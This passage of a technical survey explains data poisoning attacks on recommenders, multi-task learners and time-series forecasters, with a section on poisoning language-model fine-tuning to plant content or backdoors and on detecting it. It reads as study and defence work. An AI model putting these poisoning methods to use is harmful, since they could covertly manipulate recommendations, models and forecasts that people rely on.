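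These gains are far smaller than those on Yelp, where the list-based attack raised the hit rate from 0.2% to 44% with 1% fake users. The likely reason is how the recommenders treat missing data. The Yelp model fits only the ratings that exist, so a hundred fake ratings can outweigh the few real ones a typical item has. A model trained on implicit feedback may treat a user's not having visited a venue as weak evidence of dislike, so thousands of real users count against an obscure venue. This could also explain why Tang and colleagues found obscure items harder to promote, whereas Lam and Riedl had found that films with few ratings gained the most places. But the datasets and list lengths also differed, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

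The density of the data also affects transfer. Chen and colleagues computed fake users to attack a neighbourhood method, then used them against two other recommenders. On FilmTrust, 1% fake users gave hit rates of 22.7% against BPR, a form of matrix factorisation trained to rank items, and 20.4% against NCF, compared with 8.8% against the neighbourhood method. On the denser MovieLens data, the hit rates against BPR and NCF were both below 2%.

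Xie and colleagues tried to make transfer more reliable. They argue that poison can overfit to the surrogate, just as a model can overfit to its training data, and they look for poison that still works when the surrogate's parameters change slightly. In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. Train the surrogate on the real and fake data.
2. Move its parameters a short distance ε in the direction that weakens the attack most, which is ε∇A/‖∇A‖.
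3. Compute the gradient for the fake data at these shifted parameters, and update the fake data.

Suppose one set of fake users gives an attack loss of 1.0 and a gradient of length 8, while another gives a loss of 1.2 and a gradient of length 2. The first set is better against the surrogate. But with ε = 0.05, the worst nearby loss is about 1.4 for the first set and 1.3 for the second, so the method selects the second.

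The attacker in these experiments knows the interaction data but not the model, and again adds 1% fake users. The table gives hit rates in the top 20 on the MovieLens data, with matrix factorisation as the surrogate:

| Victim | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | With the sharpness-aware step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 6.1 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| BPR | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| LightGCN, a graph neural network | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.4 |

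As intended, the extra step helps most when the victim model differs from the surrogate. Xie and colleagues report improvements of 48% on BPR and 27% on matrix factorisation, but those percentages compare the new attack with no attack. The improvements over Tang and colleagues' attack are 30% and 5%.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. They prove a bound on the attack's loss against any victim whose parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's. Even two factorisation models can make identical predictions with parameters that are far apart, because one set of factors may be a rotation of the other, so there is little reason to expect a different type of model to have parameters that close to the surrogate's.

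### Fewer accounts and generated reviews

On a platform with a million users, 1% means 10,000 fake accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to use 0.1% or less by promoting the target through a second item, called the trigger. The attacker runs one round of optimisation for each candidate trigger and picks the one whose loss falls most, since it should be the easiest to promote to the chosen users. The fake users then interact with both items so that the recommender learns to associate the two, and promoting the trigger also promotes the target. The attacker needs part of the platform's data, or data from a closely related source, but does not need to know the recommendation algorithm.

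On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts raised the hit rate in the top 20 from zero to 1.14% of the targeted users, and five raised it to 0.38%. Ten accounts equalled 0.1% of the users in the half of the data available to the attacker, and five equalled 0.05%. Tang and colleagues' attack did not raise the hit rate with either number of accounts. The two successful results correspond to only about twelve people and four people. This estimate assumes a target group of roughly 1,050 users, which is implied by the hit rates in this experiment all being multiples of about 0.095%.

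The MovieLens results are less convincing. A single fake account appeared to raise the hit rate against matrix factorisation from 5.8% to 6.2%, but the rate without any attack differed by about as much between two sets of runs (5.4% and 5.8%). Mao and colleagues caution that results on public datasets are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms, which also check for bots and suspicious accounts.

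*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), adds written reviews to the fake ratings. Some recommenders learn from review text, and a plausible review can also make a fake account look genuine and persuade the people who read it. Their earlier attack required all the platform's data and used the language model GPT-2, which often produced incoherent or inaccurate reviews. The new attack gives a more capable model selected examples to imitate, then adapts the style of the text. The attacker optimises a weighted combination of how well the fake profiles promote the target in a surrogate recommender and how easily a detector recognises them. The attacker needs only part of the interaction data, plus public information such as product images and descriptions, and does not need to know the victim's model.

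In a federated recommender, each user's device keeps its own data and sends gradients to a central server, so an attacker who controls some devices can send false gradients instead of inventing ratings. In *Spattack* by Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026), the attacker uses the shared item parameters, which every device receives, to imitate a particular group, such as older people who buy medications and canes. The false gradients promote the target item to that group and demote it for everyone else. Yan and colleagues report that this works even when only 0.1% of users are malicious. Their attacker sees the shared part of the model in every training round, but an outsider attacking an ordinary site would not have that access.

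Attacks on deployed systems confirm that outsiders can influence commercial recommenders. Mao and colleagues cite researchers who injected fake clicks into YouTube, Google and Amazon, and others who computed fake activity to attack YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. The second group targeted recommendations based on which items people view together, a much simpler system than matrix factorisation. Yang and colleagues add that Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported similar attacks. But the hit rates given above all come from models that researchers trained themselves on public data, so we cannot infer from them how well the newer attacks would work on a live platform.

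### Detection, adversarial training and guarantees

Detection works best against small attacks. When Fang and colleagues removed the accounts their classifier flagged on Yelp, the hit rate of the influence-based attack with 0.5% fake users fell from 22.6% to 4.7%. With 3% fake users, it fell only from 54.3% to 39.7%.

A defender may also be able to spot fake users by training a second model. Tang and colleagues computed their attack on a matrix factorisation model. They found that their fake users chose venues of ordinary popularity and did not form a cluster among that model's factors, but did look suspicious in Mult-VAE's internal representation of users. This defence may not work for long, because attackers can adapt. Xie and colleagues found that the fake users from Tang and colleagues' attack formed tight clusters in LightGCN's representation, whereas those from the sharpness-aware attack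 were scattered among the real users.

An attack with a very low detection score can still be detectable. Mao and colleagues tested an existing detector on their attack and got an AUC of at most 0.22. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector therefore usually rated fake users as less suspicious than real ones, and a defender who knew this could reverse the ranking and score at least 0.78.

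They also built a simple detector based on unusual pairs of items in a profile. Its AUC was 0.72 when every fake user interacted with both the trigger and the target. When only 30% of them did so, the attack was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.61, but its hit rate fell by nearly half, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

Adversarial training prepares a recommender for manipulation by disturbing it during training. APT does this by adding its own fake users, and PamaCF by perturbing each user's factors by an amount suited to that user. Xie and colleagues tested both methods, and a detector based on principal component analysis, against the sharpness-aware attack. The three defences reduced the target's hit rate in the top ten by 2% to 19% across BPR and LightGCN. Some of those hits would have occurred without an attack, so the defences removed a larger share of the attack's effect than these percentages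 suggest, but none came close to stopping it.

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) can be built around any recommendation algorithm and gives a provable guarantee against every attack that uses up to a given number of fake users, including attacks not yet invented. It trains many recommenders on random samples of the users and recommends the items that appear most often in the recommenders' lists. If a user would receive N recommendations without an attack, at least r of them will remain whatever the fake users do. The number r depends on the user and falls as the number of fake users rises.

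As with the bagging that Li and colleagues suggested, the protection comes from samples that contain no fake users, so it weakens as the number of fake users grows. Smaller samples would contain fewer fake users, but each recommender would have less data to learn from. The operator also has to train many models instead of one.

The guarantee is designed for attacks that make recommendations worse in general, and it offers less protection against attacks that promote a single item. If N is 10 and r is 7, the attacker may still be able to fill three places on the list, and promoting an item requires only one.

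## Multi-task relationship learning: harming one task through another

In multi-task learning, related models learn from one another's data, so an attacker who can't add to one model's training data may still be able to harm that model by poisoning the data for another task. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues gave the first method for computing such poisoned data. They attacked multi-task relationship learning, which estimates from the data how closely the tasks are related and shares information between them accordingly.

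### Learning the tasks and their relationships together

Many earlier methods of multi-task learning assumed that all the tasks were similar, or needed someone to specify which ones were. *A Convex Formulation for Learning Task Relationships in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Yeung, 2012) describes a method, first presented in 2010, that learns the relationships between tasks along with the models. It allows for tasks with similar weights, tasks with opposite weights and unrelated tasks.

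Suppose there are m tasks, each with a linear model. Task i has nᵢ examples and the weight vector wᵢ, and the matrix W has these vectors as its columns. The m × m matrix Ω holds the covariances between tasks. Training chooses W and Ω to minimise

Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − wᵢ·xᵢⱼ)² + (λ₁/2) tr(WWᵀ) + (λ₂/2) tr(WΩ⁻¹Wᵀ)

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is each task's average squared error, and the second is an ordinary penalty on large weights. The third penalises weights that conflict with the relationships in Ω. For example, take two tasks with variances of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9. If both give a feature the weight 1, tr(WΩ⁻¹Wᵀ) is about 2.1, but if one gives it 1 and the other −1, it is 40. Ω must be a valid covariance matrix with a trace of 1, since otherwise the learner could escape the third penalty by making Ω very large.

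Zhang and Yeung proved that the whole problem is convex. They solve it by alternating. With Ω fixed, finding W resembles ridge regression, and with W fixed, the best Ω has a formula:

Ω = (WᵀW)^(1/2) / tr((WᵀW)^(1/2))

The learner starts by treating the tasks as unrelated. In a small test, Zhang and Yeung gave it five noisy points from each of the lines y = 3x + 10, y = −3x − 5 and y = 1. The learner estimated a correlation of −0.9985 between the first two tasks and correlations close to zero for the other pairs.

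Another experiment used data from Sarcos, a robot arm with seven joints. Each task is to predict the torque at one joint from 21 measurements of the arm's positions, velocities and accelerations. Learning the tasks together gave a lower error on all seven than learning them separately. For the second joint, the mean squared error fell from 24% of the torque's variance to 2%. The second and third joints had a correlation of −0.98, so data about one were very informative about the other.

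### Direct, indirect and hybrid attacks

Zhao and colleagues separate the target tasks, which the attacker wants to harm, from the attacking tasks, where the attacker can add data. This gives three kinds of attack:

- In a direct attack, the two sets are the same. For example, a seller posts fake reviews of the very products whose review classifier it wants to spoil.
- In an indirect attack, the sets have no task in common. If a recommender treats each user as a task, an attacker can't edit a real user's ratings but can open new accounts, each of which becomes a task.
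- In a hybrid attack, the attacker can add data to some target tasks and some others.

The attacker chooses poison points for the attacking tasks to maximise the total loss on the target tasks' clean training data after the victim trains W and Ω on the clean and poisoned data together. The labels stay fixed, and each poison point must lie within a ball that also contains all the clean points. Zhao and colleagues call the victim's part of this bilevel program non-convex, but Zhang and Yeung's convexity proof applies to it. The penalty on large weights makes the best W unique, so retraining on the same data always gives the same models.

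Their algorithm, PATOM, is a form of projected gradient ascent, like the 2016 attack on matrix factorisation:

1. Place random poison points in each attacking task.
2. Train the victim to obtain W and Ω.
3. Draw a random batch of clean examples from the target tasks.
4. For each example in the batch, move every poison point in the direction that increases the loss on that example, and return any point that leaves the ball to its surface.
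5. Retrain and repeat from step 3.

### How a poison point reaches another task

The gradient in step 4 comes from the victim's training condition, as with the support vector machine. With Ω fixed, setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

w_p = Σᵢ Φᵢₚ Σⱼ αᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, where Φ = Ω(λ₁Ω + λ₂I)⁻¹.

Here αᵢⱼ measures how strongly an example influences the models. With squared error, it is twice the example's remaining error, y − w·x, divided by the number of examples in its task. Each task's weights are a mixture of the data from all the tasks, and the entry Φᵢₚ determines how much task i's data count in the model for task p.

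Now let x̂ be a poison point in task i, with pull α̂. If α̂ and Φ stay constant, moving x̂ by a small amount moves w_p by α̂Φᵢₚ times that amount. For a target example (x, y) in task p, the gradient of the squared error with respect to x̂ is therefore

2(w_p·x − y) α̂ Φᵢₚ x.

For two tasks with variances of 0.5 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, Φ depends only on their correlation:

| Correlation | Φ within a task | Φ across tasks | Indirect push as a share of the direct one |
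|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 3.14 | 1.14 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 2.67 | 2.20 | 82% |
| −0.9 | 2.67 | −2.20 | 82%, in the opposite direction |

If two tasks have a correlation of 0.9, an attacker with no access to the target task can shift that task's weights 82% as strongly as a direct attack can, for poison points with the same α̂. A negative correlation gives no protection, because the attacker can move the poison points in the opposite direction. If the tasks are unrelated, the indirect attack has no effect.

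Tasks also benefit from each other's data through the same entries of Φ, so a victim can't reduce these entries without losing some of that benefit. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, raising λ₁ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the indirect push from 82% to 46% of the direct one, but it also makes each model rely less on the related task and shrinks all the weights.

### What the gradient treats as constant

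The formula leaves out how Ω and the α values change when a poison point moves. Zhao and colleagues justify fixing Ω by arguing that it has settled once the victim's training has converged, but the value it settles at depends on the poison.

This matters most when the tasks start out unrelated. Suppose training gives two tasks the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their correlation in Ω is 0, so the gradient for an indirect attack is also zero. If poison changed the second task's weights to (0.8, 0.6), the correlation would be 0.5, and the indirect push would rise to 36% of the direct one. An attacker might therefore do better by first making the two tasks look alike and then using the connection. PATOM recomputes Ω each time it retrains the victim, but its gradient does not guide the poison towards this two-step attack.

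Fixing the α values can have a larger effect, even with a single task. In the earlier least-squares example, the honest points were (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the poison had the label −1. Adding a small penalty of 0.05w² to half the sum of squared errors gives these derivatives of the slope with respect to the poison's position:

| Poison's position | Derivative with α fixed | True derivative |
|---|---|---|
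| 1 | −16.6 | −0.38 |
| −0.8 | −1.9 | +0.11 |

When the poison moves, the errors on the honest points change and counteract the change in slope. The shortcut ignores this, so at x = 1 its derivative is more than 40 times too large. That may matter little if the poison ends up on the surface of the ball anyway. But at x = −0.8 the shortcut's derivative has the wrong sign and would move the poison in the wrong direction, so a better gradient might make the attack stronger.

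### Tests on robot torques, landmines and digits

Zhao and colleagues tested PATOM on three datasets. They drew 300 training examples from Sarcos. Landmine has 29 tasks, one per minefield, and in each the model must tell mines from clutter using nine features of a radar image. For the MNIST digits, each of the ten tasks is to separate one digit from the rest, using 300 images of that digit and 300 of others.

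The attack converged in fewer than ten rounds on both Sarcos and Landmine. Different random starting points led to very similar results, so the later tests used a single start. This similarity makes it less likely that the results reflect a poor local maximum, but all the starts used the same approximate gradient.

They then randomly divided each dataset's tasks into target tasks and attacking tasks, in four ways, and compared computed poison with random poison. Direct attacks did the most damage. On Sarcos, adding poison equal to 30% of the clean data raised the average error on the target tasks by about 50%. Indirect attacks did less damage, but more than random poison in the same attacking tasks. In one Sarcos split, a computed indirect attack did more damage than random poison placed directly in the target tasks. In another split it did less, so the choice of attacking tasks matters.

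Indirect attacks had almost no effect on MNIST. A few hundred images are enough to train a good classifier for each digit, so the tasks gain little from being trained together and their correlations are low. This fits the formula, in which the cross-task entries of Φ are near zero when the tasks are nearly unrelated.

On MNIST, the direct attack also stopped improving when the poison reached about 10% of the clean data, and the victim's accuracy on test images then recovered slightly. Zhao and colleagues compare this to overfitting, since the attacker maximises the loss on the training data and, with a larger budget, can exploit details that do not carry over to new images.

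The attack also changed the relationships that the victim learned. In one hybrid attack on Sarcos, the attacker targeted joints 1 to 3 by adding data to joints 2 to 5. The learned correlation between joints 2 and 3 went from −0.99 to 0.99. The victim would then use data about one joint to learn similar weights for the other, when the weights should be nearly opposite.

### Is 30% a small budget?

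The attack that changed these correlations added 90 poisoned points to the 300 clean ones in each attacking task. Zhao and colleagues describe this as "only 30% data injected", which is relative to the clean data; the poisoned points make up 23% of the total. Kearns and Li's result implies that no learner can guarantee a classification error of 30% or less when an attacker controls that share of the examples. The share is also far larger than the one image in about a hundred that Biggio and colleagues used in their best-known examples, so a 50% rise in error is not strong evidence that these models are unusually fragile.

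However, a percentage of this kind does not fit the most plausible indirect attack, in which someone opens a fake account and supplies all the data for that task. Zhao and colleagues point out that such an attacker can add as many examples as they like, so they argue that indirect attacks are a serious threat even though each example does less damage.

The training objective limits this advantage. It divides each task's loss by the number of examples in the task, so an account with 10,000 ratings has no more weight than one with 100. An attacker would probably gain more from opening more accounts than from filling one with data. The fake tasks would also have to resemble the target tasks, or Ω would treat them as unrelated. The experiments do not test entirely fake tasks, because every attacking task in them also contains honest data.

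### Inspecting tightly correlated tasks

In the hybrid attacks on Sarcos and Landmine, the attacking tasks usually became strongly positively correlated with one another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an operator should look for such groups and have people check their data. Once the operator finds one malicious task, the tasks most correlated with it are the next to check.

Multi-task learning is also supposed to find strong correlations in clean data. Zhang and Yeung found a correlation of 0.81 between the third and sixth joints of the robot arm in clean data. In product reviews, electronics and kitchen appliances were the most closely related pair because most kitchen appliances are electronic. An operator who checked every group of strongly correlated tasks would spend much of the time on unpoisoned ones. A sudden change in a correlation would be better evidence of poisoning, since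 clean data are unlikely to move it from −0.99 to 0.99, but the operator would need an earlier estimate from trusted data to notice the change.

PATOM's gradients for all the poison points in one task lie along the same line, because they differ only by the factor α̂. The points may therefore bunch together as the attack proceeds, and an operator could look for this within each task as another sign of poisoning.

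Zhao and colleagues did not test the inspection or their other suggestion, a learner that separates helpful relationships from harmful ones. Their evidence for the correlated groups comes from six attacks, all with a budget of 30%. An attacker who knows about the inspection could also add a penalty for suspicious correlations, much as Li and colleagues penalised visible changes to a recommender.

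### Federated multi-task learning

The participants in federated learning, such as phones or clinics, keep their own data, and these data differ. One approach is therefore to treat each participant, or node, as a task. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020) adapted the bilevel attack to this setting. They added poison equal to 20% of the clean data at each attacking node and averaged the results over ten runs. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of classification errors on the target nodes, and the last two give the typical error in predicting the symptom scores of people with Parkinson's disease:

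| Data | No attack | Random indirect | Computed indirect | Computed direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscope images, 6 clinics | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 28.6 |
| Phone sensors, 30 people | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 29.4 |
| Landmine, 29 regions | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 13.6 |
| Parkinson's, total score | 6.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 44.9 |
| Parkinson's, motor score | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 33.0 |

Direct attacks were again much stronger than indirect ones. Sun and colleagues say that the indirect attack worked best on Landmine because its nodes are highly correlated, while those in the Parkinson's data are not. Their figures only partly support this. The Landmine error rose by 31%, which was large compared with the variation between runs. But the error for the Parkinson's motor score rose by 66%, although some of that rise also appeared with random poison. Correlation probably helps an indirect attack, as the formula for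 Φ implies, but it does not explain the differences between these datasets.

A problem with the gradient may have weakened the indirect attacks. The training objective contains the term tr(WΩWᵀ), where Ω acts as an inverse covariance, but the gradient formula uses the entries of Ω as if it were the covariance. With two nodes, the off-diagonal entries of a covariance matrix and its inverse have opposite signs, so the formula as written would move the poison in the wrong direction. This would affect direct attacks much less, because they depend on the diagonal entries, which are positive in both matrices.

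The white-box assumption is also harder to justify here, because the gradient depends on the target node's own training examples, which federated learning is designed to keep on the device. A real attacker would have to compute the gradient from similar data obtained elsewhere, and the experiments do not measure how effective the attack would then be.

### Deep multi-task models

In deep multi-task models, the tasks usually share the lower layers of a neural network, called the encoder, rather than being linked by a matrix like Ω. Each task has its own final layer. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, suggested that such a model could be attacked indirectly. Someone who wants to recognise facial expressions but has little data might add face recognition as a second task and train it on a public dataset. An attacker could then poison the public dataset to plant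 a backdoor in the shared layers. Rezaei and Liu called designing such poison a difficult open question.

Some of the best measurements of how poisoning one task in a deep model affects another come from work on privacy. *MTL-UE* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect photographs from being collected and used to train models without permission. The owner adds a faint pattern to each image, changing no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The pattern depends on the image's labels, so a model can fit the training data by learning the patterns instead of the faces, and then fails on ordinary photographs. This is technically an availability attack by the data's owner.

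To produce the patterns, the method learns a set of numbers for each class in each task, such as each age group. A second network combines the numbers for an image's labels with a summary of the image to create a single pattern. Yu and colleagues tested it on about 24,000 photographs of faces with labels for age, race and gender. In one experiment they protected two of the three tasks and left the third learnable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the unprotected task:

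| Unprotected task | Shared model, clean data | Shared model, others protected | Separate model, clean data | Separate model, others protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.5 | 88.5 | 91.9 | 91.0 |
| Race | 84.1 | 78.8 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| Age | 60.3 | 52.6 | 60.5 | 57.1 |

The patterns slightly reduced accuracy even for separate models, because all the tasks use the same altered images. The shared model lost a further 3 to 4.3 percentage points, which is a reasonable estimate of the harm that passed through the encoder. Yu and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns both the useful features and the misleading patterns.

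Sharing a model between tasks can also make it easier to poison overall. On celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, an older method of making images unlearnable reduced a shared model's average accuracy from 91.1% to 75.7%. With a separate model for each attribute, average accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 89.9%.

These attackers had far more power than those in Zhao and colleagues' study, because they altered every training image. When Yu and colleagues left some images unaltered, most of the effect disappeared. On photographs of rooms, a model trained entirely on altered images labelled 33% of pixels correctly, compared with 75% for one trained on clean data. With one image in five left clean, the model labelled 64% correctly, slightly more than the 61% it reached when trained on those clean images alone. The altered images were nearly useless for training, but they did not stop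 the model from learning from the clean ones.

### Poison that crosses tasks in language models

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *PoisonForge* that poisoning one of a language model's tasks mostly doesn't affect the others, even though all the tasks share a single set of parameters. They fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned examples of a creative writing task. The poisoned answers mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a country or a year. When the models later wrote poems, the planted content appeared in 39% of them on average, and in more than 70% for 11 of the 12 models under the most effective settings. On other tasks, it appeared in only 0.47% of answers.

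An average that low can hide a large effect on a few tasks. If planted content appeared in 60% of the answers on one task out of 140 and nowhere else, the average would be 0.43%. In a follow-up, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, therefore measured 140 other tasks one by one. They examined 108 versions of the model Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. In 23 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of the answers on at least one task that the attacker had not targeted. The spread depended heavily on which task was poisoned:

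| Poisoned task | Models | Models with at least 60% on another task | Models with a higher rate on another task than on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short verse | 36 | 16 | 3 |
| Dialogue | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| Long narrative | 36 | 6 | 23 |

For six of the models poisoned on long narratives, the most affected task was not the target but another task that asked for long texts. In two of these models, the planted name appeared in about 80% of the answers on that task but in no more than 20% on the target. This resembles the classical result that poisoning one task can affect related tasks, although nobody measured the tasks' correlations here. The attacker was also not trying to affect the other tasks.

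It makes the poisoned task harder for an operator to find. The method in *Localize-and-Detect* compares a fine-tuned model with the original, picks the three tasks where the two models' next-word predictions differ most, and searches the answers for recurring new content. It identified the correct task in 56 of the 108 poisoned models and the wrong task in one, and it raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models. Many of the poisoned models it missed rarely produced the planted content on the target task.

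*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes indirect attacks on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The attacker poisons the written reasoning in one subject to change the answers in another. In one experiment, ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training data, made a model more likely to recommend a particular VPN service, and the effect carried over from chemistry problems to questions about online privacy. Changing how the model treated a whole concept was harder. Those attacks had a success rate of 22% on unrelated tasks and worked better when the poisoned and target tasks were similar in meaning.

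Some attackers want to keep their attack on one task from affecting others. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) reports that a backdoor planted in a pretrained language model also disturbs unrelated classifiers that other people build on it, and the strange results could expose the attack. The paper proposes that the attacker use multi-task learning, training the model on the backdoor and a set of ordinary tasks together to keep the backdoor from affecting anything but its intended task.

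## Steering the forecasts of a fixed autoregressive model

The attacks on support vector machines, recommenders and multi-task learners all change what the victim learns. The 2016 attack by Alfeld and colleagues instead falsifies the recent inputs of a forecaster that has finished training, so it is a deployment-time attack, even though the paper's title includes the words "data poisoning". The attacker doesn't have to predict the effect of retraining, so the problem is not a bilevel program. For the budgets the paper considers, the attacker can compute the best attack exactly, not just a local maximum. An attacker can also corrupt a series before the forecaster learns from it, but that is a harder problem.

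### How an autoregressive model forecasts

An autoregressive model of order d predicts the next value of a series from the last d values:

x(t) = α + θ₁x(t−1) + θ₂x(t−2) + … + θ_d x(t−d)

The weights θ and the constant α come from earlier training. If the series is centred to have an average of zero, the constant can be left out. To forecast later days, a recursive forecaster feeds its own predictions back into the formula.

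Alfeld and colleagues use a model of order 2 with the weights 0.5 and −0.6. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts are:

- Wednesday: 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4
- Thursday: 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1
- Friday: 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74

The attack assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights. This assumption is milder here than in most white-box attacks, because the attacker may be able to calculate the weights from the forecasts. Someone who sees these three forecasts, and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that the model has order 2, can write two equations: −1 = 0.4θ₁ + 2θ₂ for Thursday and −0.74 = −θ₁ + 0.4θ₂ for Friday. The only solution is θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6.

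### Why lowering Tuesday raises Friday

Every forecast is a weighted sum of the observed values, however far ahead it looks. Substituting each day's formula into the next gives the effect of adding 1 to Monday's or Tuesday's value:

| Forecast | Effect of Monday | Effect of Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Thursday | −0.3 | −0.35 |
| Friday | 0.21 | −0.475 |

Suppose the attacker wants to raise Friday's forecast and can move each observed value by up to 0.5. Monday's value has a positive effect on Friday's forecast and Tuesday's has a negative effect, so the best attack raises Monday's value to 1.5 and lowers Tuesday's to 1.5. This raises Friday's forecast from −0.74 to −0.3975.

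Tuesday's value affects Friday's forecast by three routes. Raising it raises Wednesday's forecast, which lowers Friday's (0.5 × −0.6 = −0.3). Raising Tuesday's value also lowers Thursday's forecast directly, which lowers Friday's (−0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3). The third route, through Wednesday and then Thursday, has a positive effect that is too small to offset the other two (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). An attacker who looked only at the weight on the most recent day, which is positive, would have changed Tuesday's value in the wrong direction.

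These effects fade as the forecast looks further ahead, because the usual models are stationary, which means roughly that a disturbance dies out over time. In this model, the effect of a falsified value swings between positive and negative, but on average it shrinks by about 23% a day. By the tenth day ahead it is less than a tenth of its original size, so a small change in the inputs has little effect on a distant forecast.

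### The attack as a quadratic program

Alfeld and colleagues do the substitution with a one-step matrix, S, which moves the series forward by one day. To forecast three days, the attacker starts with a list of three values, (0, 1, 2), where the zero fills the place of an older value that the model does not use. The rows of S are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −0.6, 0.5). The first two rows shift the values along by one place, and the last row computes the next value. Multiplying by S once gives (1, 2, 0.4), and multiplying by it three times gives (0.4, −1, −0.74), the full forecast. (The general formula in the paper has one zero too few in the last row.)

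For a forecast of h days, let Z be the matrix that adds the zeros to the front of the attacker's list of changes, δ. Then M = SʰZ is the table of effects above, and the falsified forecast is f + Mδ, where f is the honest one. If t is the attacker's target for each day, the attacker minimises

(f + Mδ − t)ᵀ W (f + Mδ − t)

where the diagonal entries of W state how much each day matters. Multiplying this out, halving it and dropping the terms that do not depend on δ leaves

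½δᵀQδ + cᵀδ, with Q = MᵀWM and c = MᵀW(f − t).

This function is convex. When the budget consists of linear limits on δ, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

### Three kinds of budget

Alfeld and colleagues attach each budget to a different attacker:

- **Per-step budget.** A hacker sends fake visits to a website from a network of hijacked computers. The hacker can add up to β visits a day but cannot remove real ones, so 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ β.
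- **Total budget.** A trader in natural gas uses a private store of gas to inflate past figures. The changes cannot be negative, and they add up to at most β.
- **Soft budget.** A paper mill can raise its electricity use by running heaters or lower it by cutting production. It has no fixed limit but pays a cost of λδᵀHδ, where H describes how expensive each change is.

The soft case has no constraints, so the attacker can set the gradient of the whole objective to zero. This gives Qδ + c + 2λHδ = 0, and therefore

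δ = −(Q + 2λH)⁻¹c.

Suppose that an attacker in the earlier example wants Friday's forecast to be 0 and ignores the other days. The best attack depends heavily on the budget:

| What the attacker may do | Monday | Tuesday | Friday's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | −0.74 |
| Move each value by up to 0.5 either way | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.3975 |
| Add up to 0.5 to each value | 1.5 | 2 | −0.635 |
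| Add up to 1 in total | 2 | 2 | −0.53 |
| Make any change, at a cost (λ = 0.05, H = I) | 1.42 | 1.05 | −0.20 |

Attackers who can only increase values are at a serious disadvantage here, because they cannot lower Tuesday's value, which has more influence on the forecast. Under the soft budget, an attacker changes each value in proportion to its effect on the forecast, so Tuesday's value moves more than twice as far as Monday's.

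### Targets that no attack can reach

Even an attacker with no budget limit cannot produce every forecast. Alfeld and colleagues give the example of a target of 1, 10 and 10 for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. If the first two forecasts are 1 and 10, the model must predict 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4 for Friday, whatever the attacker did to the values for Monday and Tuesday. The closest the attacker can get, weighting all three days equally, is about −1.1, 11.7 and 6.5. The remaining gap, which Alfeld and colleagues call the attacker's "disappointment", depends only on the model and the target, so a larger budget does not reduce it.

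### Tests on random models and gas prices

Alfeld and colleagues compared the optimal attack with two simpler ones. The random attacker tries 100 random attacks and keeps the best. The greedy attacker makes the best change to the most recent value, then works backward one value at a time without revising the changes already made. In the example, a greedy attacker who wants all three forecasts to be zero would set Tuesday to 0.49 and then Monday to 0.29, although setting both to zero would have achieved the target exactly.

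The first test used four random stationary models of order 5, each forecasting seven days. The attacker could change each past value by up to a third and was given 1,000 random targets per model. The greedy attack did better than the random attack on one model, worse on another, and neither clearly won on the other two. The optimal attack necessarily did at least as well as both, but Alfeld and colleagues say it was unclear whether the gain was significant.

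They then drew 1,000 models and tested one target on each. Greedy was slightly better than random on average, and both were much worse than the optimal attack. The four models in the first test were evidently too few to show this. In both tests they left out the worst 5% of results, which formed a long tail.

The disappointment had a similar distribution for all four models because seven forecasts that depend on five past values can vary in only five of seven dimensions. The random targets had no preferred direction, so an average of two-sevenths of a target's squared length was unattainable under any of these models.

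For a more realistic test, they fitted a model of order 5 to US natural gas prices from 2014 and forecast ten days. One attacker wanted the centred price to spike to 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days and stay at zero on the others. A second wanted two dips of the same size. Each had a total budget of 0.1 and could only raise past values. The first attacker came close to the best achievable forecast and produced both spikes. The second produced the later dip but little of the earlier one.

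The model itself is symmetric between spikes and dips. Reversing the sign of every past value reverses the sign of every forecast, so the best achievable forecasts for an attacker seeking a spike and one seeking a dip are mirror images. The difference between their results must come from the budget and the starting prices. An attacker who can only raise past values can lower a forecast only by raising values on days that have a negative effect on it.

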